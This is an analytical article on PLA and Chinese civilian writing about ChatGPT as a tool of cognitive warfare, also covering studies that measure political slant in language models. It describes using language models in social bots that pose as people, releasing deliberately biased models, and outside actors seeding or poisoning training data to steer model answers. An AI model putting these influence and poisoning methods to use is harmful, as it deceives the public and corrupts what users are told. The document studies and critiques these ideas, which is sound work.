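# Chinese military commentary on ChatGPT and other language models as tools of cognitive warfare

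## PLA newspapers and the idea of cognitive warfare before ChatGPT

Since early 2023, officers and lecturers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have written in PLA newspapers that ChatGPT and similar programs give the United States a new way to shape what Chinese people think, and that China should have this capability too. Most of the ideas in these essays are older than ChatGPT. Analysts abroad read them for a glimpse of a debate inside the Chinese military that outsiders seldom see.

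### The newspapers and their authors

PLA Daily (解放军报), the army's official newspaper, prints news and signed essays on military theory, many of them on its "Military Forum" page. The PLA's publications also address the general public through a social media brand called Jun Zhengping. Irene Zhang (2023) writes in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!*, a set of translations for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the Chinese public mostly ignores the military press, apart from an occasional viral article, but that the PLA uses it to train and educate its own people. The navy's newspaper, People's Navy, has a similar role. It ran Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in a series meant to help naval personnel understand the wars they may have to fight, according to the article's American translators.

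The essayists are mostly teachers and researchers at the military's own institutions. Several work at the National University of Defense Technology, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. Others belong to the Academy of Military Sciences or the Army Command College. Readers can infer from these affiliations that the essayists study war professionally, but not that they command units or have any say in what the PLA buys.

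The "Military Forum" page of August 4, 2022 suggests that signed essays in PLA Daily have an editor's approval but that contributors are expected to disagree with one another. It names a responsible editor and a contact address, and it carries a running series on cognitive domain operations alongside a rubric for "contending views" (PLA Daily, 2022). *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* (Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023) suggests a sensible reading of a related term, "social media warfare": it is not doctrine, but its appearance in print indicates that the military considers the subject important enough to bring to the troops' attention.

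The official texts give cognitive warfare less weight than the essays do. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a US congressional commission that the PLA's dictionary of military terms, last published in 2011, defines none of the "cognitive" vocabulary. He attributes the claim that the mind is the new focus of war to one group of PLA researchers, many of them specialists in influence operations. A 2020 strategy textbook from the PLA's National Defense University lists different new domains: space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence.

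The most detailed comparison of the PLA Daily essays with Western research is Naganuma (長沼, 2025), *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* ("Characteristics of the cognitive domain operations envisaged by the PLA"), published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies in December 2025. Naganuma points out that China's 2019 defense white paper covers intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which artificial intelligence is used throughout weapons, command and information, but not cognitive operations. In October 2022 Xi Jinping called for a larger share of combat capabilities in "new domains", without naming the mind as one. Four months later, a PLA Daily essayist interpreted the phrase to include it. Authors fairly typically use such essays to attach a favored idea to a leader's phrase and see whether others adopt it.

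### What the essayists mean by cognitive operations

Cognitive warfare (认知战) is conflict over what people perceive, believe and decide. PLA authors more often write about cognitive domain operations (认知域作战), a term that implies the mind is a domain of warfare, like land or sea. Some use both terms interchangeably in a single essay, and Naganuma finds no clear difference between them.

Naganuma's central definition comes from an article by Liu Shuguang in PLA Daily on October 5, 2022. Liu describes cognitive warfare as a contest of consciousness and thought that takes place in peacetime as well as in war. One side selects, processes and passes on information to influence judgments, change perceptions and win people over, and so turns the real situation to its advantage. The information need not be false under Liu's definition, though other essayists list disinformation and deepfakes among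 the means, along with ordinary text, pictures and storytelling.

The essays that Naganuma collects also define the targets, operators and aims of cognitive warfare broadly. The targets include heads of government, soldiers, social elites and the general public. The operators may be psychological warfare troops, but also journalists, actors, doctors, teachers and online influencers. The operations are meant to break morale and misdirect decisions in the enemy's army, and to spread distrust of the government, divide opinion and, at the extreme, bring down the state. The final aim is to make the opponent submit with little or no fighting. Chu and Zhu (储 and 朱, 2024) give much the same account in *俄乌冲突中的认知域对抗*, a study of the war in Ukraine from the National University of Defense Technology. They describe people's will, beliefs and emotions as the direct object of attack.

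This definition is so wide that it is hard to say what it would exclude. It is therefore a poor guide to what any PLA unit does, but an author can fit almost any new communication technology into it. Naganuma also judges that Chinese authors, despite an old tradition of attacking the enemy's heart, have not yet built a scientific theory to match Russian "reflexive control". That is a developed theory of how to feed an opponent prepared information so that he freely makes the decision one wants.

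### American vocabulary, Chinese worries

PLA authors often credit the idea of cognitive warfare to the US military, and they are right about the vocabulary. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute both trace the term "cognitive domain" to a report on network-centric warfare that the Pentagon sent to Congress in 2001. Network-centric warfare meant linking sensors, commanders and weapons so closely that everyone shared one picture of the battle. A 2005 Pentagon document described the cognitive domain as the fighter's mind, including intangibles such as leadership, morale, unit cohesion, experience and situational awareness. Zeng Huafeng of the National University of Defense Technology and a co-author gave almost the same list when they defined "cognitive space" in PLA Daily in 2017.

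The borrowing had begun by August 2003, when the PLA Daily author Chen Bingyan discussed network-centric warfare and divided cognitive superiority into four parts: perception of the battlefield, knowledge, psychology, and decisions based on the other three. PLA writing of the mid-2000s dealt largely with how commanders make decisions in wartime. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2019 article dates a change of subject to 2013 to 2016. By then PLA authors had watched the 2009 Iranian protests and the Arab Spring, and they concluded that Washington could use social media to set off color revolutions, the official Chinese term for popular uprisings that bring down a government with Western encouragement. Zeng and his colleague Shi Haiming wrote about "national cognitive security" in 2013 and published a book on "mind superiority" in 2014.

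Naganuma dates the appearance of the phrase "cognitive domain operations" in PLA Daily to around 2015, though authors at China's National Defense University place its first scholarly use as early as 2010. From the late 2010s it became the PLA's main concept for online influence operations, updating the "three warfares" of the early 2000s (psychological, public opinion and legal warfare) for an age of artificial intelligence. The PLA's interest was no longer only defensive. In June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, an article with co-authors from Base 311, the PLA's psychological warfare unit facing Taiwan, urged the army to replace hand-run fake accounts with software that would generate content by itself and choose when and how to post it.

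Analysts differ on how far American influence explains the PLA's interest in cognitive warfare, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga has himself given two explanations. His 2023 study for the research organization RAND, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*, found that the interest was "in large part driven by" US operational concepts. In his 2024 testimony, he said it was fundamentally about the security of the Party's rule, whatever PLA authors say about its American origin. Both statements can be true if PLA authors took the terms from the United States but were motivated by the Party's fear of foreign information. He also found one case in which PLA authors wrongly described a 2016 US Army manual as focusing on the cognitive domain, apparently because they had relied on other PLA sources instead of reading the manual.

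Evidence of cognitive warfare in practice during these years comes mainly from Taiwan. During Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and the Chinese exercises around it, Taiwan's defense ministry counted 272 items of false information in about a week. Of these, 130 targeted the morale of troops and civilians, 91 tried to create an expectation of unification by force, and 51 targeted the government's authority. Naganuma concludes that cognitive domain operations have moved from theory into practice. The pressure rose with the exercises, as 241 of the items appeared after they began. Most items came from anonymous accounts, so the count does not show who wrote them. The source is clearer for a photograph from the PLA's Eastern Theater Command that seemed to show a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate at close range. Taiwanese fact-checkers found signs of doctoring in it.

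### Two senses of "cognitive"

These essays use "cognition" in two senses, and the reader has to work out each time which one the author means. The first, which foreign analysts mostly write about, is the opinions and loyalties of a target population. The second is commanders' grasp of the battlefield, meaning what they can see, how well they understand it and how quickly they decide.

An essay in PLA Daily (2021), published on May 18, treats cognition only in this military sense and does not discuss public opinion. It covers the time an army needs to observe, orient itself, decide and act. The author puts that cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to zero in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, where drones found and struck targets almost at once. The author argues that a commander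 who relies on experience alone is now too slow, and that intelligent machines improve the cognitive ability of the army's "brain".

Both senses go back to the American source. The Pentagon's 2005 document had a separate "social domain" for culture, values, attitudes and beliefs, and Naganuma observes that much of this has since moved into the cognitive domain. Japanese defense researchers at the time translated "cognitive" with a different word, closer to "awareness". Chinese usage never settled on one meaning. The character 域 can mean a territory, a field of activity such as the economy, or a dimension of war, and Naganuma finds at least five meanings for "cognitive space". The concept also includes brain science. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony lists four aspects: reading the brain, controlling it, imitating it in computers, and strengthening it in one's own soldiers.

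The difference matters for language models. An officer who recommends one for "cognitive" purposes may want a staff assistant that condenses reports for a commander, or a tool for persuading foreigners. Misleading enemy commanders falls under both headings, since it attacks both their thinking and their side's command.

### The article of March 21, 2023

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Chinese authors turned to the algorithms that decide what people see online. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024) follows their work. These authors contrast older propaganda, which sent one message to a mass audience, with influence built up from data on individuals. The PLA Daily page of August 2022 had already carried an essay on "fan wars". It described how software draws "portraits" of users from their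 identity, interests and location, then sorts them into like-minded groups, which creates the conditions for clashes between those groups.

On March 21, 2023, PLA Daily published the fullest newspaper version of the theory, by Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie of the National University of Defense Technology. In Irene Zhang's translation, they describe a cycle that begins with profiling the audience. The operator turns data about people's habits, finances and contacts into labels, which the three writers compare to the pixels of a picture, and groups people with similar labels so that they can be addressed together. An algorithm then tailors the information for each group. Platforms and search engines show its members what they are likely to accept, and as the range of what they see narrows, they conform and gradually lose their independent judgment. Their changed opinions then change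 their behavior. The public may become disorderly, and key individuals may doubt a war or misread their own country's strategy. The operator observes the behavior, corrects the profiles, adjusts the recommendations and begins again.

The authors repeatedly write that "foreign militaries believe" something but, as Zhang remarks, never specify whether the PLA hopes to use such methods or expects to face them. This phrasing lets them describe an offensive technique in detail while formally warning against it. They offer little evidence that the technique works. They cite "experience" as proof that reshaped beliefs lead to the intended behavior, but name no campaign in which this happened in the passages Zhang translated. They also greatly understate how hard it is to get from narrowed information to lost judgment, since people who see one-sided material on a platform still talk to relatives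 and colleagues. The scheme also needs enormous amounts of personal data. The Special Competitive Studies Project cautions that PLA theory is often well ahead of PLA capability, and considers it unclear whether the army can do what its authors propose.

Zhang presents the article among writings on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. The translated passages, however, describe recommendation software, which selects and delivers content. They do not mention language models, although ChatGPT had been public for almost four months. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, PLA authors had paid ChatGPT little attention until that same March. In his testimony, he argues that it suited them so well because social media had already made it possible to target an audience, and generative AI could make it possible to tailor the message, which until then had taken a great deal of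 human labor.

### How a language model comes by its answers

A recommendation algorithm selects existing material, while a large language model, the kind of program on which ChatGPT runs, composes new text. One of the two main sources of its answers is the training text. The developer runs an enormous quantity of writing through the program, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage will continue. The model picks up tendencies rather than a list of approved answers, and these tendencies depend on what the training text contains, how often, and in which languages. If most of the pages about a territorial dispute are in English, the model's account of the dispute will probably lean toward what English-language authors wrote.

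The second source is tuning. The developer pays people to write sample answers or to pick the best of several, then trains the model further to make the preferred kind more likely. Through tuning, the company decides what the model refuses to do, how warmly it addresses users and how it handles disputed political questions. Many products also look up web pages while they answer, so whoever writes those pages has some influence on the answers. A political slant can come from the training text without anyone intending it, or from tuning, by design or by oversight, and a reader who sees only the answer can seldom tell which.

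## April 2023: ChatGPT described as an American instrument of infiltration

On April 4, 2023, two weeks after the essay on audience profiling, PLA Daily published "Generative AI: A New Weapon for Cognitive Confrontation" by Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan of the Political Work Research Institute at the Academy of Military Sciences. Political work in the PLA covers indoctrination, morale and the Party's control over the army, so Chen and Xu focused mainly on how ChatGPT could affect what people believe.

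Chen and Xu start from the premise that a machine's opinions are its developers' opinions. In Irene Zhang's translation, they write that people create and control generative AI, however fast it develops. Developers set the stance of the program's answers by choosing its training data and design. Chen and Xu allow that a machine may also malfunction or escape control, but they do not pursue the point. They claim that OpenAI worked much harder on English than on Chinese, that Chinese makes up only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's training text, and that the English answers are more logical and accurate. From this they conclude that the program obviously has a cultural leaning, which regular users will find it hard not to absorb.

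The Party calls this danger ideological infiltration, meaning the spread of foreign political values inside China with the aim of weakening Party rule. That aim is the hard part to prove, and Chen and Xu never claim in Zhang's translation that the US government gives OpenAI instructions. They rely on comparisons with what they say the United States did with earlier technologies.

### Habit, information, emotion and standards

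Chen and Xu describe four ways a model could influence its users, beginning with habit. People stop examining a free and convenient product once it becomes part of their routine. Chen and Xu compare ChatGPT with the early internet and early operating systems, which they say Western companies offered cheaply or for free until competitors were "hooked". ChatGPT also has a free version, and it comes across as a "confidant" or a "little assistant". Someone who trusts it completely will, they think, gradually come to share its makers' views without noticing.

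Free software did make customers dependent, but Chinese offices ran American operating systems for decades, and Chen and Xu give no evidence that this changed anyone's politics. A chatbot may well be more persuasive than an operating system, since it can discuss politics, but in that case the history of operating systems is poor evidence of its influence. Access was also an obstacle, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and people there had to get around the restrictions before they could form a habit of using it.

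Chen and Xu also argue that the United States has used its technological lead to promote American values through the internet, large databases and information products, and that its early lead in generative AI gives it a new tool for this. They warn that seemingly objective data may have been "colored" or even "rotted", and they want China to protect its data as a strategic resource. This is their most plausible argument, because most readers can recognize an editorial, but a chatbot's summary of a territorial dispute often doesn't show what the program drew on or left out.

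Chen and Xu offer no historical precedent for their argument about emotion. They argue that people want comfort, novelty and excitement, and that a pleasant chatbot meets emotional needs that modern life leaves unmet. They believe this can draw users into narrow, one-sided and superficial thinking. It is not clear why the result would favor the United States. A program that indulges its users would presumably agree with a Chinese nationalist as readily as with a liberal. If ChatGPT instead keeps pushing American views, it will annoy the nationalist and become less appealing. The developer can't fully indulge users and promote American views at the same time, and Chen and Xu do not discuss this conflict.

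Their argument about standards is more about power than persuasion. They accuse the United States of building its values into technology that other countries cannot do without, and of using its control over the internet and international payment systems to suppress voices and actions that differ from the West's. They warn that ChatGPT could do the same by forcing "standard answers" on its users, and conclude that China needs strong information systems of its own. The payments example is serious because a bank that loses access has few other ways to move money abroad. China did not depend on ChatGPT in this way in April 2023. The Chinese search company Baidu had presented its own chatbot the month before, and the argument would apply only if Chinese products stayed so poor that people felt they had to use an American one.

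The essay is a warning, but foreign analysts also read it as evidence of what PLA authors think is possible. Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites it when discussing PLA writing on slow, subtle influence, which includes the tactic of releasing deliberately biased models to the public. He thinks PLA authors normally emphasize foreign threats, and that this is no reason to assume the PLA would not use the same methods.

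### Mao Weihao and Wang Wenbo

Nine days later, on April 13, PLA Daily carried an article by Mao Weihao, who taught at the Army Command College in Nanjing. Mao argues that as countries digitalize, opinions and emotions spread faster among the public, which leaves more room for cognitive attack and defense. According to Mao, ChatGPT could quickly analyze public feeling and extract useful information, or write false statements to disturb people's emotions. Mao adds that with subtler tactics, an attacker could damage a government's image, divide a society and even overthrow the government, and so "subdue the enemy without fighting", a phrase from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*.

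Chen and Xu worry about a person who talks to ChatGPT and trusts it. Mao describes a different danger, in which somebody else uses ChatGPT to study a target and to write what he reads. Restricting access to American chatbots would protect Chen and Xu's user but not Mao's target, who may never have used the program. The model's political slant also matters much less in Mao's case, provided that the model follows instructions.

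Mao then cites a July 2020 report from Project AIR FORCE, a division of RAND, on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and forces of all its services. The report lists natural language processing as one of six categories of artificial intelligence. Such software could extract intelligence from speech and text and pass it to squad leaders or individual soldiers, alerting them to dangers and opportunities. Mao argues that ChatGPT uses exactly the technology that the US military is concentrating on.

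The link is loose, because natural language processing is a broad field that includes translation and speech recognition, and the RAND report came out more than two years before ChatGPT. Helping a squad leader understand a radio message is also a very different task from persuading a foreign public. Mao uses "cognitive" first for a population's opinions and then for a commander's grasp of the battlefield.

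Zhang Tong's *China’s military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, published in the South China Morning Post, called Mao's article the Chinese military's first public discussion of the program. This is wrong, since Chen and Xu had discussed ChatGPT by name nine days earlier in the newspaper that published Mao's article. Mao's article may still have been the military's first public discussion of how an army might use ChatGPT. Chen and Xu wrote mostly about what it could do to China, while Mao, according to Zhang Tong, also considered using it for gathering intelligence from the internet in peacetime and for battlefield reports in war. Whether Mao meant this as a warning about the United States or as a goal for the PLA is disputed.

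The most emotional of the three pieces, by the columnist Wang Wenbo, appeared on April 14 under the PLA's social media brand, Jun Zhengping. It begins with the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) announcement that it would use ChatGPT and similar technology in its work. Lakshmi Raman, the agency's head of AI, cited the need to keep up with China, Russia and Iran, which Wang dismisses as an excuse. He argues that a country so good at starting "Twitter revolutions" and color revolutions with false information must want generative AI for its ability to forge. Wang gives no evidence that the CIA planned to use the technology for anything beyond summarizing documents, which is useful to any intelligence agency.

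Wang's article, published under the PLA's own brand, offers a false precedent. He writes that during the tension between India and Pakistan in 2019, Reuters "released" thirty deepfake videos, which inflamed nationalists in both countries and made the crisis worse. In a note to her translation, Irene Zhang explains that Reuters had identified thirty deepfakes and reported on them. Other Chinese outlets correctly wrote "discover" (发现) where Wang wrote "release" (发布), and Zhang suspects that he changed the verb deliberately to support his point about Western media. The two words share their first character, so it may instead have been a careless slip.

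Wang also argues that a country that lets a "generation gap" in technology open up will be beaten. In 1937, Japanese troops advanced to the Marco Polo Bridge (Lugou Bridge) outside Beijing, and full-scale war followed. Wang writes that the Chinese understood only then what they had lost by missing the age of steam engines, combustion engines and generators. Zhang notes that the article ties this grievance to American controls on technology exports. The argument would apply to any important technology that the United States had first, so it does not depend on whether ChatGPT has a political slant.

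### Where the 0.1 percent comes from

Chen and Xu introduce their figure for Chinese training text with the words "information shows" and name no source. The figure matches one published for GPT-3, an older model that OpenAI released in 2020. *All Languages Matter* (2023) lists that model's training text as 92.65 percent English and 0.10 percent Chinese. These numbers probably come from OpenAI, since *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) refers to statistics that the company posted online, with English at about 93 percent of roughly 197 billion words. The Chinese share would then be about 200 million words.

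OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, rather than GPT-3. The company did not publish a breakdown by language, so *All Languages Matter* offers the GPT-3 figures only as a rough reference. Chen and Xu, or whoever they relied on, seem to have applied a GPT-3 figure to ChatGPT.

They were probably right that the share was very small. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates the mix of languages from a model's tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces that depend on the text the developer built it from. For GPT-3.5, it estimates that all languages other than English together make up 3.2 percent, and computer code well over half. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, the non-English share is 39.0 percent, but Chinese is still not among the eight most common of these languages, the smallest of which is Hindi at 1.4 percent. So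 the figure of 0.1 percent should not be applied to later models, but OpenAI's greater use of other languages does not seem to have favored Chinese very much.

The larger problem is Chen and Xu's inference from the number. A shortage of Chinese text is a good explanation for clumsy or inaccurate Chinese answers, but it is weaker evidence of a model's political leaning. Chinese text includes newspapers from Taiwan and writing by dissidents abroad, and English text includes the English editions of Chinese state media. Determining a model's leaning requires looking at its answers.

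### Measuring the slant

Chinese civilian scholars repeated the argument that ChatGPT is an American instrument of infiltration. In *A Reshaped World?*, published in translation by the Washington think tank CSIS, scholars at Huaqiao University write that whoever sets a model's algorithms and output preferences holds "discursive power", the power to determine how people talk about an issue. Guo Yonghu and Zhang Hanyu of Jilin University go further in *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China*, a 2023 article translated by Crain. They assert that ChatGPT's answers essentially support America's vilification of China, but quote no answer as evidence. Yang Xiaotong of Zhejiang University was still making a similar case in 2025, describing the interface, training data and algorithm as channels of infiltration.

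*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026) gives the general claim some support. The researchers asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to describe 3,991 political figures, as an ordinary user might, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labeled the figures by political position to see which positions each model favored.

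The models' ratings of people varied with both the maker's region and the language of the question. The clearest contrast for the PLA's argument is between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American group rated much more favorably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese group rated much more favorably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

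Chen and Xu, however, were worried about Chinese people using an American model, most of whom would presumably write in Chinese. Buyl and colleagues found that, on average across all the models, questions in Chinese produced more favorable assessments of figures sympathetic to the People's Republic, and less favorable ones of its critics, than questions in other languages. A Chinese user of ChatGPT may therefore get answers closer to Beijing's position than an American does. The American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, which does not fit well with the idea of a single set of American "standard answers".

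Each model rated its own description, so a difference in how models judge tone could look like a difference in their politics. Because the scores are relative, they show that two groups of models disagree, but not which group is closer to the truth, and the researchers deliberately avoid calling any model neutral. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones.

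Even a perfect measurement of slant would not prove the PLA's claims about intent or about the effect on people. The answers that Buyl and colleagues collected do not show whether a slant was intended. A Chinese model might describe dissidents less favorably because of instructions given during tuning, or because censors had already filtered its training text. An American model might describe them more favorably just because the English-language press does. The experiment also involved no users, so it cannot show that reading these descriptions changed anyone's mind, let alone made them lose faith in their government.

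### The same charge from both sides

One objection to Chen and Xu's essay is that China openly does what they accuse the United States of doing covertly. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, requires providers and users to uphold "socialist core values" and prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. China's internet regulator released the draft on April 11, a week after Chen and Xu's essay and two days before Mao's.

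A defender of the PLA authors could reply that these rules are public and cover only services offered to people in mainland China. On this view, a government that sets rules for its own citizens is not infiltrating another country, whereas an American company spreads its values around the world and calls them neutral. The reply has some merit, because Chinese users know, or can find out, what the law requires of their chatbots. But the distinction fails once a Chinese company offers the same model to foreigners. And if developers control what a model thinks, as Chen and Xu maintain, that must apply to Chinese developers as much as to American ones.

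US officials have drawn that conclusion. In autumn 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate and misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested for comparison. This is more direct evidence of political content than the 0.1 percent figure, because the center examined the models' answers. However, the center was evaluating a foreign competitor and is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on China. The finding also does not show that DeepSeek's users believed the narratives.

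American think tanks had made the charge earlier, in similar language. CNAS's *Generative AI Could Be an Authoritarian Breakthrough in Brainwashing* (2023) appeared on February 26, more than five weeks before Chen and Xu's essay. It warns that generative AI will help dictators produce persuasive propaganda in huge quantities, and urges the United States and its allies to invest aggressively in counter-propaganda. Chen and Xu also use a foreign threat to argue for investment at home. There is no sign that they had read the CNAS piece, and they would hardly have needed to, since military and security writers in many countries argue for new capabilities this way.

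At the event recorded in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the retired US admiral Mark Montgomery said that authoritarian governments were tailoring propaganda so that AI tools used by Americans would pick it up. He said traditional news organizations had given them an opening by leaving a gap in the material that models cite. If he is right, Chinese or Russian state media can influence the answers of a model built by an American company, which undermines the premise that developers are in control. PLA authors also took up the possibility of outside influence on models in 2026, when they accused Japan of poisoning training data.

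*Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence by the private security company Recorded Future, describes a June 2024 article from China's police university. The article warns that ChatGPT, trained mostly on English text, could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the Party's ideological leadership there. Recorded Future sees the opposite risk, that PLA analysts who rely on models trained to agree with the Party may write less objective reports, and their commanders may make worse decisions as a result.

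## May 2023 to 2024: language models as a capability China should build

On May 9, 2023, five weeks after Chen and Xu's warning, PLA Daily published an essay by Wang Ligong and He Bing on how to win at "cognitive defense and offense". In the passages that Irene Zhang translated, Wang and He write about what "we" should do, whereas the March essay on audience profiling attributed its methods to foreign militaries. Zhang thinks Wang and He drew on experience with social media and on United Front work, the Party's long practice of winning over people outside its ranks.

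Wang and He offer five principles. The first is speed. People remember the first account of an event best, so China should get its version out early and leave its opponents to prove theirs. The second is softness, which means learning what an audience cares about and doing more "sharing" and less "indoctrination". This is also a criticism of Chinese propaganda. The others are confusion (mixing truth and falsehood so that the enemy can't easily check either), innovation, and an indirect approach that hides one's intentions.

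ChatGPT appears in only one sentence, under innovation, as proof that artificial intelligence is changing the world. Wang and He's example of technology at work is profiling and grouping opponents, much as in the March essay, using big data, cloud computing, the Internet of Things and blockchain. It is hard to see how blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, would help persuade anyone. A language model would be more useful for the principle of softness, since it can write in a foreign audience's own idiom, but they do not make that connection. PLA Daily was willing to print their open call for offense, but the essay does not show that Wang and He had thought much about what a language model does.

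### More specific proposals

Articles in specialist journals had discussed the subject in more depth. Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes an April 2023 article by Zhou Zhongyuan and two co-authors at China Electronics Technology Group, a state company whose 28th Research Institute supplies command systems to the PLA. The article argued that social bots, automated accounts that pose as people on social media, could use ChatGPT to reply to other users and hold long conversations as well as post. It also argued that giving each of these bots a personality and opinions would make them more influential and harder to spot than the paid human commenters whom Chinese internet users call the "water army".

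In June 2023, Chen Changxiao and three co-authors argued in the magazine Military Digest that generative AI favors the attacker, because operations can reach more people, move faster and blend into daily life. They were especially interested in "information cocoons", closed groups whose members hear only one another. Creating them used to be expensive, and it was easy to notice because the operator had to use topics that were already popular. The four writers expected ChatGPT to make the process cheaper, faster and less visible.

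Their main claim is about cost and concealment, and they do not claim that a machine will find better arguments than a person. American researchers had reached a similar view. *The Rise of Generative AI* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023), quoted in Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony, places the advance in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message".

PLA authors had recommended such tools before ChatGPT became famous. In 2022, Long Yameng and Zhou Yang wrote in the journal Military Correspondent that, because Western countries were smearing China, "we must have the courage to use social bots" and drown out the enemy's social networks. On December 8 of that year, about a week after ChatGPT's release, Zhang Zhiwei of the PLA's Nanjing Political College discussed in PLA Daily what generative AI could do for "initiators of military action". PLA authors were therefore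 already recommending the technology as well as warning about it before May 2023, and Long and Zhou did both in one sentence.

Xiao Xiong's *浅谈生成式人工智能在认知战塑势阶段的运用* ("On the use of generative AI in the shaping phase of cognitive warfare", 2024) considers the long period before a confrontation when each side tries to turn conditions in its favor. According to the abstract, this phase takes a great deal of time and money to produce results, so a cheap and efficient way of producing content has a huge advantage. Xiao says the question to discuss now is how to use generative AI effectively for this purpose. He does not mention foreign militaries in the abstract.

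Xiao's article is weaker evidence of PLA thinking than its subject suggests. Xiao works at the Command College of the People's Armed Police in Tianjin. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, but it is separate from the PLA and mainly handles internal security. The article shows that the idea had spread to that force. It appeared in issue 9 of 2024 of 数码设计 ("Digital Design"), which is not a military journal, so its publication does not show that any military editor approved of it.

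### One sentence, two readings

*China's ChatGPT War*, published in August 2023, was an early survey of PLA articles on generative AI. Josh Baughman wrote it as an analyst at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research institute on the Chinese military. He sorted the military uses the articles proposed into seven groups, one of which was the cognitive domain. To show what the PLA hopes to achieve in that domain, he used a passage from "Military Application of Large Model Technology" that describes damaging a government's image, dividing a society and overthrowing the government.

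Mao Weihao had used nearly the same words in PLA Daily on April 13. Irene Zhang argues that Mao "clearly implies" that the United States will use its lead in language models against other countries. She therefore presents the passage as a Chinese fear, while the other analyst presents it as a Chinese aim.

In Zhang's translation of the sentence, Mao does not name the attacker and calls the victim only "the target country". Chinese sentences often omit the subject, so an English translator has to supply "it", "they" or "we", and the choice can make the author seem more definite than he was. The text that follows gives some support to Zhang's reading, since Mao turns at once to the US military's interest in the same technology. The other two PLA pieces from that April were also about an American threat.

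Baughman's reading also has support. Mao says that these tactics achieve Sun Tzu's ideal of "subduing the enemy without fighting", which sounds more like an ambition than a complaint. Zhang Tong of the South China Morning Post took the article to be about how ChatGPT could make the Chinese military more effective. But the March essay used the same line from Sun Tzu soon after describing what foreign militaries believe, so the quotation doesn't show which reading is right. Zhang Tong also reports Mao's remark that human innovation could provide an edge over AI, but that is inconclusive too, because it would be useful advice both to an army that expects to face such systems and to one that plans to rely on them.

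If two articles contain nearly the same sentence, one author probably copied the other or both used a common source. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that Zhou Zhongyuan and Chen Changxiao each soon reused the text of their 2023 ChatGPT articles in a second journal, so reusing text was not unusual in this literature. A stock sentence about what a technology can do is poor evidence of what any particular author fears or wants, so Zhang's "clearly" is too strong. Baughman's conclusion is more plausible, but Long and Zhou's call for bots supports it much better than this passage does.

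The habit of attributing methods to "foreign militaries" causes the same difficulty. Sometimes the attribution is literal, because PLA researchers follow American doctrine closely and often retell press reports about the Pentagon's covert accounts. It is also convenient, as in the March essay, because China officially maintains that it does not interfere in other countries' affairs.

Some authors may see no difference between warning about a US capability and recommending that China build its own. The US Defense Department's 2023 report on China, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga quotes, says Beijing regards its influence operations as defensive when they counter what it sees as Western subversion. Many PLA researchers believe that such subversion is under way. In July 2023, for example, Zhang Guangsheng wrote that Washington was working on an "influence machine" to combine machine-written content,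 personal targeting and mass distribution. Someone who believes this can sincerely describe a Chinese version as defense.

### What PLA authors doubt

PLA authors also wrote about the technology's limits. In March 2023, Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, advised readers of PLA Daily neither to underestimate nor to overestimate generative AI. He pointed to problems with training data, the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers, and the question of how far people can trust it. Other authors raised much the same problems over the following months, and Baughman's survey also lists cost. An article from May 2023 noted that models make up information and struggle with puns, cultural symbols and historical allusions.

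Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found more technical objections in PLA Daily. One is that ChatGPT's answers are close to random on military subjects missing from its training text. Another is that an army collects plenty of material from reconnaissance and intercepted messages, but nobody has labeled it for training, and the enemy has deliberately falsified some of it. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, concludes that PLA authors understand the dangers about as well as American authors do.

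He thinks they are betting on AI anyway because they expect it to create new forms of war in which today's problems no longer matter. One comparison in the PLA articles is with London in the early twentieth century, where the manure from 300,000 horses seemed an unsolvable problem until cars replaced the horses. The comparison assumes that AI will work, which is the point in dispute.

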